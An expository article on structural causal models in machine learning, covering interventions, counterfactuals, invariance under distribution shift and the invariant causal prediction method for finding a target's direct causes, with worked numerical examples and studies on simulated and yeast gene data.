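# Structural causal models in machine learning: invariant prediction and causal discovery

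## Structural causal models and why some predictions survive change

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise term, which stands for every influence the modeller left out. Geneticists and economists wrote such equations for much of the twentieth century. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined them with graphs and a notation for actions, and machine learning researchers have largely adopted his version.

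Machine learning researchers took up structural causal models because ordinary training picks up whatever regularities the examples contain, including those specific to where and when the data were collected. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The classifier learns to tell the animals apart by background, so it fails on a cow at the beach. A structural causal model offers a way to work out in advance which regularities should hold in a new setting. If a change alters only some of the model's equations, a prediction that depends only on the others should still work.

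### Equations and graph

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write the model as a list of assignments:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the parents of $X_i$ (its direct causes among the other variables), $f_i$ is a function and $U_i$ is the noise. The noise terms are independent of one another. An equation together with the distribution of its noise is called a mechanism. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the causal graph, which the standard theory assumes has no cycles.

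The sign := marks an equation as an assignment, which runs in one direction only. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), gives the example of a disease $x$ and a symptom $y$ with $y = \beta x + u$. Algebraically, this can be rewritten as $x = (y-u)/\beta$, which could suggest that the symptom causes the disease. Under the assignment $y := \beta x + u$, changing the disease changes the symptom, but suppressing the symptom does not affect the disease.

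Arjovsky and colleagues use a model small enough to work through by hand:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2.$$

All the noise is Gaussian with mean 0. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $s$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, and the task is to predict $Y$. For example, $Y$ could be the severity of an illness, $X_1$ an exposure that causes the illness, and $X_2$ a laboratory reading.

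Because the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism, $P(x_1, y, x_2) = P(x_1)\,P(y \mid x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid y)$, and in general

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

The same distribution can also be factored as $P(x_2)\,P(y \mid x_2)\,P(x_1 \mid y)$, but these factors do not correspond to processes in the system. The difference becomes apparent as soon as somebody changes part of the system.

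### Seeing and doing

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind sets a variable to a constant. Pearl writes it as $do(X = x)$, which replaces the equation for $X$ with $X := x$ and keeps the rest of the model. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls this a hard intervention, in contrast to a soft one, which changes a function or a noise distribution without fixing the variable's value.

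Pearl's truncated factorisation gives the joint distribution after $do(X = x)$ as the product of all the original factors except the one for $X$, with $X$ set to $x$ wherever it still appears. So $do(X_2 = 100)$ removes $P(x_2 \mid y)$ and leaves $P(x_1)\,P(y \mid x_1)$, which means the joint distribution of exposure and illness does not change.

At $s = 10$, patients with an observed reading of 100 have an average severity of about 95, because a high reading is strong evidence of severe illness. But if a technician types 100 into every record, the average severity stays at 0. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the everyday example of a barometer on an espresso machine. It is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler until someone breaks it and sets the needle to zero, which doesn't change the pressure.

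For $X_1$, which has no causes inside the model, forcing a value and observing it give the same distribution for $Y$. This is not true of every variable, and correlations alone are not enough to tell when it is. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen plot two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Knocking out gene A lowers the trait because gene A causes it, while knocking out gene B has no effect because gene B only shares a common cause with the trait.

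### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation implies about another. Intervention concerns what would happen under an action. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular observed case if some variable had been different.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical hospital in which observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities differ sharply. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and nearly all of them do. Physicians give a drug mostly to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others.

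At the level of association, 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not, because the physicians had been giving it to people who were going to do well. At the level of intervention, the drug lowers survival, since 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it and 40% would if nobody did. At the counterfactual level, the model implies that the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about 89% of the untreated patients who survived. The physicians therefore chose well when deciding whom to treat.

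The equations are given in the toy hospital, but usually they are unknown. Data from one level can then almost never settle a question at the next, according to the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove for models whose observed variables take finitely many values. A level collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every other model that agrees with it on all lower-level facts also agrees on the higher-level ones. The theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them.

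For example, let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be fair coin flips, with $X = U_1$ indicating treatment and $Y$ indicating recovery. In one hospital, $Y = U_2$, so treatment has no effect. In another, $Y = U_2$ for treated patients and $Y = 1 - U_2$ for untreated patients. Half of all patients recover in both hospitals, treated or not, so a randomised trial finds no effect in either, and no experiment of any size can tell the two hospitals apart. But suppose a patient was treated and died, which means $U_2 = 0$. Without treatment, this patient would still have died in the first hospital but would have recovered in the second.

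The general proof builds rival models in a similar way. To separate intervention from association, Bareinboim and colleagues replace any model whose variables are dependent with one in which a single hidden noise variable determines all the observed variables. This keeps the observed distribution but removes all causal effects. To separate counterfactuals from interventions, they take two settings of the noise and swap their responses with a small probability, in a way that leaves every interventional distribution unchanged.

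Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly, but it requires assumptions beyond the data, such as a known graph, a restriction on the functions, or a claim about what differs between two data sets. Much of the disagreement over causal methods in machine learning is about whether these assumptions are believable.

Once the equations and the noise are known, counterfactuals can be computed with arithmetic. Kaddour and colleagues describe the standard steps as abduction, action and prediction. Suppose one patient in the running example has $X_1 = 2$, $Y = 5$ and $X_2 = 4$. Abduction recovers the noise values $N_1 = 2$, $N_Y = 5 - 2 = 3$ and $N_2 = 4 - 5 = -1$. Action replaces the equation for $X_1$ with $X_1 := 0$. Prediction solves the new equations with the same noise, giving $Y = 0 + 3 = 3$ and $X_2 = 3 - 1 = 2$. Without the exposure, this patient would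 have had a severity of 3 and a reading of 2.

Unlike the counterfactual, the intervention $do(X_1 = 0)$ gives the distribution of severity if nobody in the population were exposed, which has mean 0 and variance $s$. The counterfactual is a single number because the observations determine this patient's noise exactly. Otherwise, abduction would give a distribution over the noise, and the counterfactual would also be a distribution. A causal graph with conditional probabilities but no equations is enough for interventions but not for counterfactuals, because it has no noise term to recover.

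### Reading independence from the graph

The graph alone, without the equations, implies that certain variables are independent, and the rule for finding them is called d-separation. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set $S$ of conditioning variables blocks a path if some variable on the path is in $S$ and either passes influence along ($A \to B \to C$) or influences both its neighbors on the path ($A \leftarrow B \to C$). $S$ also blocks a path if two of its arrows point into the same variable ($A \to B \leftarrow C$), called a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between the two variables, they are independent given $S$.

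Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two or more variables, creates a dependence between its causes. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coins. Once we learn that at least one landed tails, the two become dependent, because heads on one now implies tails on the other.

To represent distribution shift, we add a variable $E$ to the graph for the environment, which is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a country or an experiment. $E$ has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. If only the laboratory differs, the graph becomes $X_1 \to Y \to X_2 \leftarrow E$. Given $X_1$ alone, $Y$ is independent of $E$ because the only path between them runs through the collider $X_2$. Conditioning on $X_2$ as well opens that path, so the relation between $Y$ and a predictor that uses the reading $X_2$ can change from one hospital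 to the next.

### Why prediction from the parents survives

The same conclusion follows from the equations. Let an environment $e$ arise from any interventions at all, so long as none of them touches $Y$. Then $Y$ still obeys $Y = f(\mathrm{PA}, N_Y)$, with the same function and the same noise distribution. The parents of $Y$ are not among its descendants, so their values depend only on other noise terms, and $N_Y$ is independent of them. Fix the parents at some value $p$:

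$$P(Y^e \le y \mid \mathrm{PA} = p) = P(f(p, N_Y) \le y).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $e$, so the distribution of $Y$ given all its parents is the same in every such environment, even though the parents' own distributions may be quite different. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear models in a few lines by the same reasoning, then use the invariance to build a statistical test for the causes of $Y$.

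A prediction may not survive change unless it uses all of the target's parents, meaning its direct causes. If an exposure affects an illness only through some intermediate condition, a prediction from the exposure alone fails once a drug controls that condition. Peters and colleagues point out that leaving out one of several parents can also make a prediction fail.

Adding an effect of $Y$ is the more tempting mistake, because effects are often such good predictors. By Bayes' rule,

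$$P(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto P(y \mid x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid y).$$

The factor $P(y \mid x_1)$ is stable, but $P(x_2 \mid y)$ depends on the laboratory instrument that produces the reading $x_2$, so recalibrating the instrument changes the whole expression. If the instrument is never recalibrated, using the reading improves the prediction.

The equality holds for each value $p$ of the parents, but in practice a model can learn the right response only at values that occur in its training data. If a hospital's training data include no heavily exposed patients, the model has to extrapolate to predict outcomes for such patients, even if the mechanism is stable.

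### The cost of ignoring it

The risk of a predictor is its average loss, such as squared error, over the distribution of the data. That distribution is unknown, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain, statistical learning theory guarantees that ERM comes close to the lowest achievable risk, given enough data and a suitably restricted class of functions. The guarantee covers new data drawn independently from the same distribution, so it does not hold when the distribution shifts.

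Arjovsky and colleagues therefore write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of predictor $f$ in environment $e$ and take the worst case as the thing to minimise:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment that permitted interventions could produce, including many that nobody has observed. Training data come from a few of these environments.

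Suppose there are two training environments, one with $s = 10$ and one with $s = 20$. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on both features gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(s+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $s/(s+1)$. These are 0.091 and 0.909 in the first environment, and 0.048 and 0.952 in the second. ERM on an equal mixture of the two gives 0.0625 and 0.9375. $X_2$ gets most of the weight because the reading ($X_2$) differs from the severity ($Y$) by noise of variance 1, while the exposure ($X_1$) differs from it by noise of variance $s$, and the regression weights each feature in proportion to its precision. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any $s$.

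The table compares the squared error of two fixed predictors. One uses $X_1$ alone with coefficient 1. The other uses both features with the coefficients fitted at $s = 10$.

| Situation in use | $X_1$ alone | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 10$, as in training | 10 | 0.91 |
| $s = 20$ | 20 | 0.99 |
| $s = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| $s = 10$, $X_2$ set to 0 | 10 | 18.3 |
| $s = 10$, $X_2$ set to 100 | 10 | about 8,283 |

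In the environments that resemble training, the predictor that uses the reading has the lower error, by a factor of eleven or more. Anyone who compared the two on held-out data from the same hospitals would reject the causal one. The order reverses in the last three rows. When $s$ is tiny, the exposure is a nearly perfect predictor, but the fitted weights largely ignore it. When the reading is stuck at 0, its average value, the error of the predictor that uses it is nearly twice that of $X_1$ alone. When the reading is stuck at 100, the error is 800 times that of $X_1$ alone.

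Interventions can push $X_2$ arbitrarily far, so any linear predictor with a nonzero weight on $X_2$ has unbounded worst-case risk. The same holds for any weight on $X_1$ other than 1. Only $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has finite worst-case risk, which equals the largest noise variance that the set of environments allows for $Y$. Minimizing the maximum risk over just the two training environments would not select this predictor, because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ very well in both.

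The worst case may not be the right criterion. A hospital that trusts its laboratory has good reason to prefer an error of 0.91. The choice depends on a judgement about future interventions, and the training data do not supply that judgement because nobody had tampered with the laboratory when they were collected.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation used three assumptions, and each of them can fail.

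Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. This assumption can fail. For example, a clinic that starts screening for the exposure may also begin to treat exposed patients earlier. The mechanism of $Y$ then changes along with $X_1$, and the old relation between exposure and severity no longer holds.

The next assumption is that nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. If a new strain adds 5 to every patient's severity, the parents no longer predict severity correctly, and no feature selection will help. Peters and colleagues require the noise of $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment, while Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the mean of $Y$ given its parents stays the same and that the noise variance stays within a finite range. The running example satisfies only the looser condition, because going from $s = 10$ to $s = 20$ doubles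 the noise in $Y$ and so changes the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$. The mean of that distribution is still $X_1$, and the best squared-error prediction depends only on the mean.

The last assumption rules out a hidden common cause of $Y$ and its parents. Suppose an unrecorded factor $H$, say poverty, raises both exposure and severity, with $X_1 := H + N_1$ and $Y := X_1 + H + N_Y$, and let all three noise sources have variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ then gives a slope of 1.5, because people with high exposure also tend to have high $H$. If exposure is assigned at random, the slope drops to 1. The mechanism of $Y$ is the same in both cases, but the first slope also includes the influence of $H$. Peters and colleagues note that the requirement is somewhat weaker than full independence of all the noise, since the noise of $Y$ only has to be independent of the noise of its ancestors.

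Pearl argues that observational data cannot test any single causal assumption in isolation, but that a whole model often has testable consequences, namely the independences implied by d-separation. Kaddour and colleagues are more pessimistic and list untestable assumptions among the reasons why progress in the field is hard to measure. The assumption that there are no interventions on $Y$ may be the easiest of the three to defend. In a gene-knockout experiment, for instance, the experimenter knows which gene was cut.

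### From autonomy to independent mechanisms

The idea predates causal graphs. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked why economic relations that fit past data so well kept failing on new data. He compared them to the relation between a car's throttle position and its top speed, measured on a flat, dry road. That relation may be very accurate and good enough for driving, but it depends on every working part of the car and can fail when any of them changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, describe parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo called such relations autonomous, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch, and he measured a relation's degree of autonomy by how large a class of possible structures it would hold in.

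Haavelmo called relations of the throttle kind confluent. A confluent relation is derived by combining several others, and it can never be more autonomous than the relations it came from. The regression of $Y$ on both features is confluent because its coefficients mix the mechanism of the illness with that of the laboratory. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy, which concerns changes that could happen, from persistence, which concerns changes that do happen. A fragile relation may last for decades if nothing disturbs it. He did not think that logic or statistics could identify the autonomous relations, and he called finding them "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art."

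Other economists turned autonomy into an operation on equations. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea of modeling an action by replacing an equation to Haavelmo in 1943. They follow it through Jacob Marschak and Herbert Simon to Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who called it "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl says he learned what the operation does to a graph from a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes.

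Machine learning adopted these ideas as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged, which is Haavelmo's autonomy, and knowing one mechanism also gives no information about another. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) cites a formal version for a cause $X$ and an effect $Y$, in which the shortest description of their joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$.

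The standard example is altitude and temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between the countries. The distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it, but the distribution of altitude given temperature need not be.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, as stated in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, is that small distribution changes usually affect only a few of the causal factors at once. In a factorisation that does not follow the causal graph, many factors tend to change together. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, for two variables, if one causal mechanism changes, both factors of the reversed factorisation change. In the running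 example, raising the variance of $X_1$ from 10 to 30 while holding that of $N_Y$ at 10 changes $P(x_1)$ but not $P(y \mid x_1)$. Both $P(y)$ and $P(x_1 \mid y)$ change, since the variance of $Y$ rises from 20 to 40 and the slope of $X_1$ on $Y$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Sparsity, the assumption that only a few mechanisms change at once, is empirical and may not hold. Under the definition of a structural causal model, a war or a pandemic could alter every mechanism in a data set at once, including the mechanism of $Y$.

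## Testing which predictors stay invariant across environments

The relation between $Y$ and its parents stays the same in every environment where nobody intervenes on $Y$. Usually nobody knows which features are the parents, so Peters and colleagues use this invariance to find them. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from several environments, tests every set of features for an unchanged relation to $Y$, and reports the features that appear in every set that passes.

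The analyst must know which environment each observation came from, but need not know what differed between the environments or which variables the differences affected. The analyst can also create environments by splitting one data set by a variable that $Y$ does not influence. For instance, to study which American pupils earned a bachelor's degree, Peters and colleagues compared those who lived within ten miles of a four-year college with those who lived further away.

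### The procedure and its guarantee

With $p$ candidate features there are $2^p$ subsets, including the empty set. For each subset $S$, the method tests the hypothesis that the distribution of $Y$ given the features in $S$ is the same in every environment. In the linear version, this means that the same regression coefficients hold everywhere and that the residuals, the part of $Y$ that the regression leaves unexplained, have the same distribution everywhere. For the empty set, the hypothesis is simply that the distribution of $Y$ does not change. The output is the intersection of all the subsets that the test does not reject:

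$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the linear case. The first fits a regression to all environments but one, predicts $Y$ in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than sampling noise would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the other environments.

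The guarantee is that $\hat S$ contains only true parents with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level of the test. To prove it, let $S^*$ be the true set of parents. The hypothesis is true for $S^*$, so a valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever the test keeps $S^*$, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that one of its members lacks. Therefore

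$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge P(S^* \text{ not rejected}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof relies only on the test of $S^*$. The other $2^p - 1$ tests can all give wrong results without weakening the guarantee, so the method needs no correction for testing many subsets. But the guarantee covers only false inclusions, and an empty output satisfies it trivially.

The same reasoning gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each coefficient, the method takes the union of the intervals from all the surviving sets. These unions cover the true coefficients with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$, because the test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and the intervals from $S^*$ miss the true coefficients with probability at most $\alpha$.

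### Four subsets in the running example

In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, an exposure causes an illness, which affects a laboratory reading. The noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in both environments. From the first environment to the second, the variance of $X_1$ rises from 10 to 20 and the noise variance of $X_2$ rises from 1 to 4. With unlimited data, the four regressions give the following results.

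| Features | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Residual variance, first | Residual variance, second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 20 | 30 | rejected |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | kept |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.95 | 3.53 | rejected |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.286, 0.714 | 0.91 | 2.86 | rejected |

Only $\{X_1\}$ survives, so the method correctly returns the exposure.

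If only the laboratory changes, the variance of $Y$ is 20 in both environments, so the empty set passes the test along with $\{X_1\}$. Their intersection is empty, so the method returns no predictors. The same happens with data from a single environment, because nothing changes and the empty set always passes.

If only the exposure changes, the empty set fails, but $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passes because the laboratory works the same way in both environments. The intersection of $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is still $\{X_1\}$.

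Changing $Y$'s noise violates the method's central assumption. If its variance rises from 10 to 20 along with the exposure's, the residual variance of the regression on $X_1$ doubles and the test rejects the true set. In this case the test also rejects the other three sets, so the method returns nothing rather than a false result.

Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear Gaussian models with unlimited data, the method finds all the parents if every feature has an environment that intervenes on it alone. Far fewer interventions are often enough. For example, if one parent receives an arrow from each of the others, intervening on that parent alone lets the method find them all for almost all values of the coefficients, except those that make effects cancel exactly.

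### Simulations and a test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues drew 100 random scenarios from linear Gaussian models and generated 1,000 data sets in each. They compared their method with ordinary regression and with algorithms that infer a whole causal graph. Their method's rate of false selections stayed at or below the intended 0.05, while every other method's rate reached 0.4 or more in some scenarios.

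LiNGAM, an algorithm that exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 54 scenarios, although no theory justifies using it on interventional data. Invariant causal prediction was best in 23. Greedy interventional equivalence search, which searches for the best-scoring graph and was given the intervention targets, was best in 14, and its purely observational counterpart in 3. An analyst who wants the best single guess may therefore prefer another method to invariant causal prediction, but only invariant causal prediction limited how often it selected a false cause.

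The yeast study used data from real interventions, with the activity of 6,170 genes measured in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the normal samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They split the strains into three groups and predicted the effects of each group's deletions using only the other two, so that the effects being predicted were not in the training data.

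They counted a predicted effect of one gene on another as correct if deleting the first pushed the activity of the second outside the central 98% of its normal range. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this criterion, so random guesses would be correct about that often. To make the search feasible, they used a standard prediction method to pick ten candidate causes for each target gene and tested only subsets of up to three.

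The method produced eight predictions that could be checked against the deletion strains, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four right in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Two graph-based methods each got two of their eight top-ranked pairs right, and ranking by correlation got one or two of its top eight right.

The result held up only partly when Peters and colleagues varied the settings. Choosing the candidates with a different regression method gave five correct out of eight, and loosening the requirement that some subset fit the data well gave nine out of 21. Every variant beat the base rate, but the counts are very small. More than 800,000 gene pairs meet the criterion for an effect, including indirect effects, and the main analysis found six of them.

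Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2018) called the method's caution "very appealing" in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*. They thought the long-standing scepticism about algorithms for finding causes was justified, because an analyst usually cannot check the output against the data at hand. The yeast data are unusual in allowing such a check.

### Which sets are invariant

The method finds few causes partly because the parents are rarely the only invariant set. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes all of them. Suppose a patient's blood type has no bearing on the illness. Adding it to the exposure leaves the prediction unchanged in every environment, so the larger set is invariant too. The same is true of any feature that is not a descendant of $Y$. Patel proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that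 contain all the parents and no descendant of $Y$:

$$\{S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S,\ S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\}.$$

The parents are then the unique smallest invariant set. Patel calls one of the conditions parent activation. It requires the environments to differ enough that the relation to $Y$ changes for any set missing a parent, and it fails in the running example when only the laboratory changes. The other condition, descendant activation, requires the same for any set that includes a descendant of $Y$, and it fails when only the exposure changes. Only parent activation matters for the intersection of the invariant sets, because it ensures that every invariant set contains all the parents.

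Parent activation can fail even when the environments change every parent. If $Y$ levels off at high values, a large shift in one parent can push $Y$ onto the plateau, where the other parents no longer have a visible effect. Patel notes that data cannot rule out such cancellations.

This description suggests reporting the smallest set that passes instead of the intersection. Patel tried both rules on simulated data with 1,000 features, four of them parents. With 2,000 samples, the smallest-set rule returned an average of 0.62 false causes per run and the intersection returned none. If the test wrongly accepts a small set, that set determines the output of the smallest-set rule, but it can usually only shrink the intersection. Ordinary sparse regression on the pooled data found all four parents and six false ones.

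### Getting more from an empty intersection

The sets that pass the invariance test can be informative even when their intersection is empty. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) looked for causes of national fertility rates, treating continents as environments. Three sets of features passed the test, and each contained a measure of child mortality. One contained the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality. These rates are so closely correlated that either can stand in for the other, so no feature appeared in all three sets.

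Heinze-Deml and colleagues report defining sets, each a smallest possible group of features that shares at least one member with every surviving set. Here the two mortality rates form a defining set. If the method's assumptions hold, at least one of them is a parent of the fertility rate, with the usual probability of $1-\alpha$.

They also predicted the change in each country's fertility from 1973 to 2008 without using data from its continent. The invariant method's intervals, designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time, did so in 88% of cases. A random forest, a standard prediction method, used all the features, but its intervals contained the true change in only 61% of cases. The invariant method's intervals were typically much wider because they combine the intervals of every surviving model.

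*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) identifies ancestors of $Y$ (its direct and indirect causes), which is a weaker result than identifying direct causes. It returns the union of all invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set. This union contains only ancestors of $Y$ and always includes the output of invariant causal prediction. Suppose the environment changes $A$, which causes $B$, which causes $Y$. Both $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are invariant, so their intersection is empty, but their union contains both causes. If only the laboratory changes in the running example, the union is also empty because the empty set is invariant.

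A Bayesian version replaces the intersection with a probability for each set. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, start from a prior $p(S)$ and multiply it by one ratio per observation:

$$p(S \mid \text{data}) \propto p(S) \prod_{e}\prod_{i} \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^{S})}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^{S})}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the outcome under a model fitted to all environments together, and the denominator is its probability under a model fitted to environment $e$ alone. If $S$ is invariant, the two models give similar probabilities and the ratios are close to 1. If not, the product of the ratios tends to shrink as data accumulate.

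Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior probability concentrates on the true set when only one invariant set exists, but Patel shows that there are usually several. In the running example with only the laboratory changing, the data favour neither the empty set nor $\{X_1\}$, so the prior largely determines the choice between them. The Bayesian version can return more features than the intersection, but some of its confidence may come from the prior rather than the environments.

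### Nonlinear relations

The guarantee requires a test that rarely rejects the true parents. A linear test can fail at this when the mechanism is not linear. In an example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, $X_1$ varies with the environment and

$$X_2 := \sqrt{3X_1 + U_2}, \qquad X_3 := \sqrt{2X_1 + U_3}, \qquad Y := X_2^2 - X_3^2 + U_Y.$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $Y = X_1 + U_2 - U_3 + U_Y$. A linear regression on $X_1$ is therefore invariant, even though $X_1$ is only an indirect cause of $Y$. A linear regression on the actual parents, $X_2$ and $X_3$, is not invariant. Selecting $X_1$ is a mild error because $X_1$ is an ancestor of $Y$, but in another example the linear method selects an effect of $Y$.

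The general hypothesis is that $Y$ is independent of the environment given the features in $S$. Without further assumptions, no test of conditional independence can both control its error rate and detect violations. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six tests that make different assumptions. The most reliable one fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment.

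Heinze-Deml and colleagues found in simulations that all six tests kept the rate of false selections near or below 0.05 but identified few parents. They scored each output by its overlap with the true set of parents, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The best tests averaged about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three.

For one target, increasing the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 lowered the score. Small biases in the fitted regressions became statistically significant, so the tests rejected the true parents more often.

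Patel compares whole conditional distributions using kernels, which are functions that measure similarity between data points, and so avoids choosing a form for the mechanism. But the tests wrongly rejected the true parents more often than the intended 5% of runs. One natural design did so in 49% of runs, another in all of them, and the design Patel adopted in 6% to 9%. Big differences between environments make invariance more informative, but they also leave few comparable cases across them, which makes the tests less reliable.

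### Hidden variables and interventions on the target

Invariance can hold even when some variables are hidden. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hidden mediators from hidden confounders. If an exposure acts on an illness only through an unrecorded condition, the exposure replaces that condition as a parent of the illness in the graph of observed variables. The relation between exposure and illness stays invariant as long as nobody intervenes on the condition. In a simulation with eight observed features, three hidden variables and no hidden confounding, the paper's version of the test recovered the right causes in 92% of 50 runs.

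A hidden common cause of $Y$ and one of its parents is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, poverty $H$ raises both exposure and severity, with $X_1 := H + N_1$ and $Y := X_1 + H + N_Y$. If the variance of $N_1$ rises from 1 to 3 while the variances of $H$ and $N_Y$ stay at 1, the slope from regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The ordinary test then rejects $\{X_1\}$, even though the mechanism of $Y$ is unchanged.

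Peters and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis for this situation. Instead of running a regression, they look for a coefficient $\gamma$ that gives $Y - \gamma X_1$ the same distribution in every environment. In the example,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - \gamma X_1) = (2-\gamma)^2 + (1-\gamma)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_1) + 1.$$

The change in $N_1$ leaves this unaffected only if $\gamma = 1$, the true causal coefficient. The guarantee against false causes still holds, provided that the environments do not change $H$. However, a direct search over possible coefficients takes time exponential in the number of features.

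If there is a hidden confounder, every set usually fails the original method's test and the output is empty. However, a wrong set may pass. Peters and colleagues prove that in that case, under some further assumptions, a set containing only ancestors of $Y$ also passes. The output would therefore contain only direct or indirect causes of $Y$, with high probability.

If at most $V$ environments involve interventions on $Y$ itself, they suggest letting a set of predictors pass when its relation to $Y$ is the same in all but $V$ environments. This preserves the guarantee but makes it easier for wrong sets to pass. Oates and colleagues would go further and let the causal structure itself vary somewhat between data sets.

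### The cost of searching

Thirty features have more than a billion subsets. The search can stop early only when the output is certain to be empty, which happens if the empty set passes or if the sets that have passed already have no feature in common. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or preselecting features, as they did for the yeast data. Preselection may introduce errors by discarding a parent. Wu and colleagues avoid the full search by approximating the probability that each feature belongs to the invariant set. They report that their method was the most accurate of those they compared on the yeast data, using 6,169 genes without preselection.

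In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that even deciding whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in two environments is NP-hard for linear models. They assume that the exact variances and covariances are known, so the difficulty does not come from sampling noise. Unless P = NP, no shortcut can be both fast and reliable on every problem.

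The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each clause has seven satisfying combinations of values, and Gu and colleagues create one feature for each combination and one extra feature. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and every regression coefficient equals 1. In the second, two features are correlated if they contradict each other or come from the same clause. The coefficients stay at 1 only for a set with the extra feature, one feature per clause and no contradictions, and such a set gives a solution to the 3SAT problem.

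The translation preserves the number of solutions, so the problem remains hard even when only one non-empty invariant set exists. Gu and colleagues also show that approximating an invariant predictor to within a small error is hard.

These results rest on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which remains open. They do not show that the search must take exponential time.

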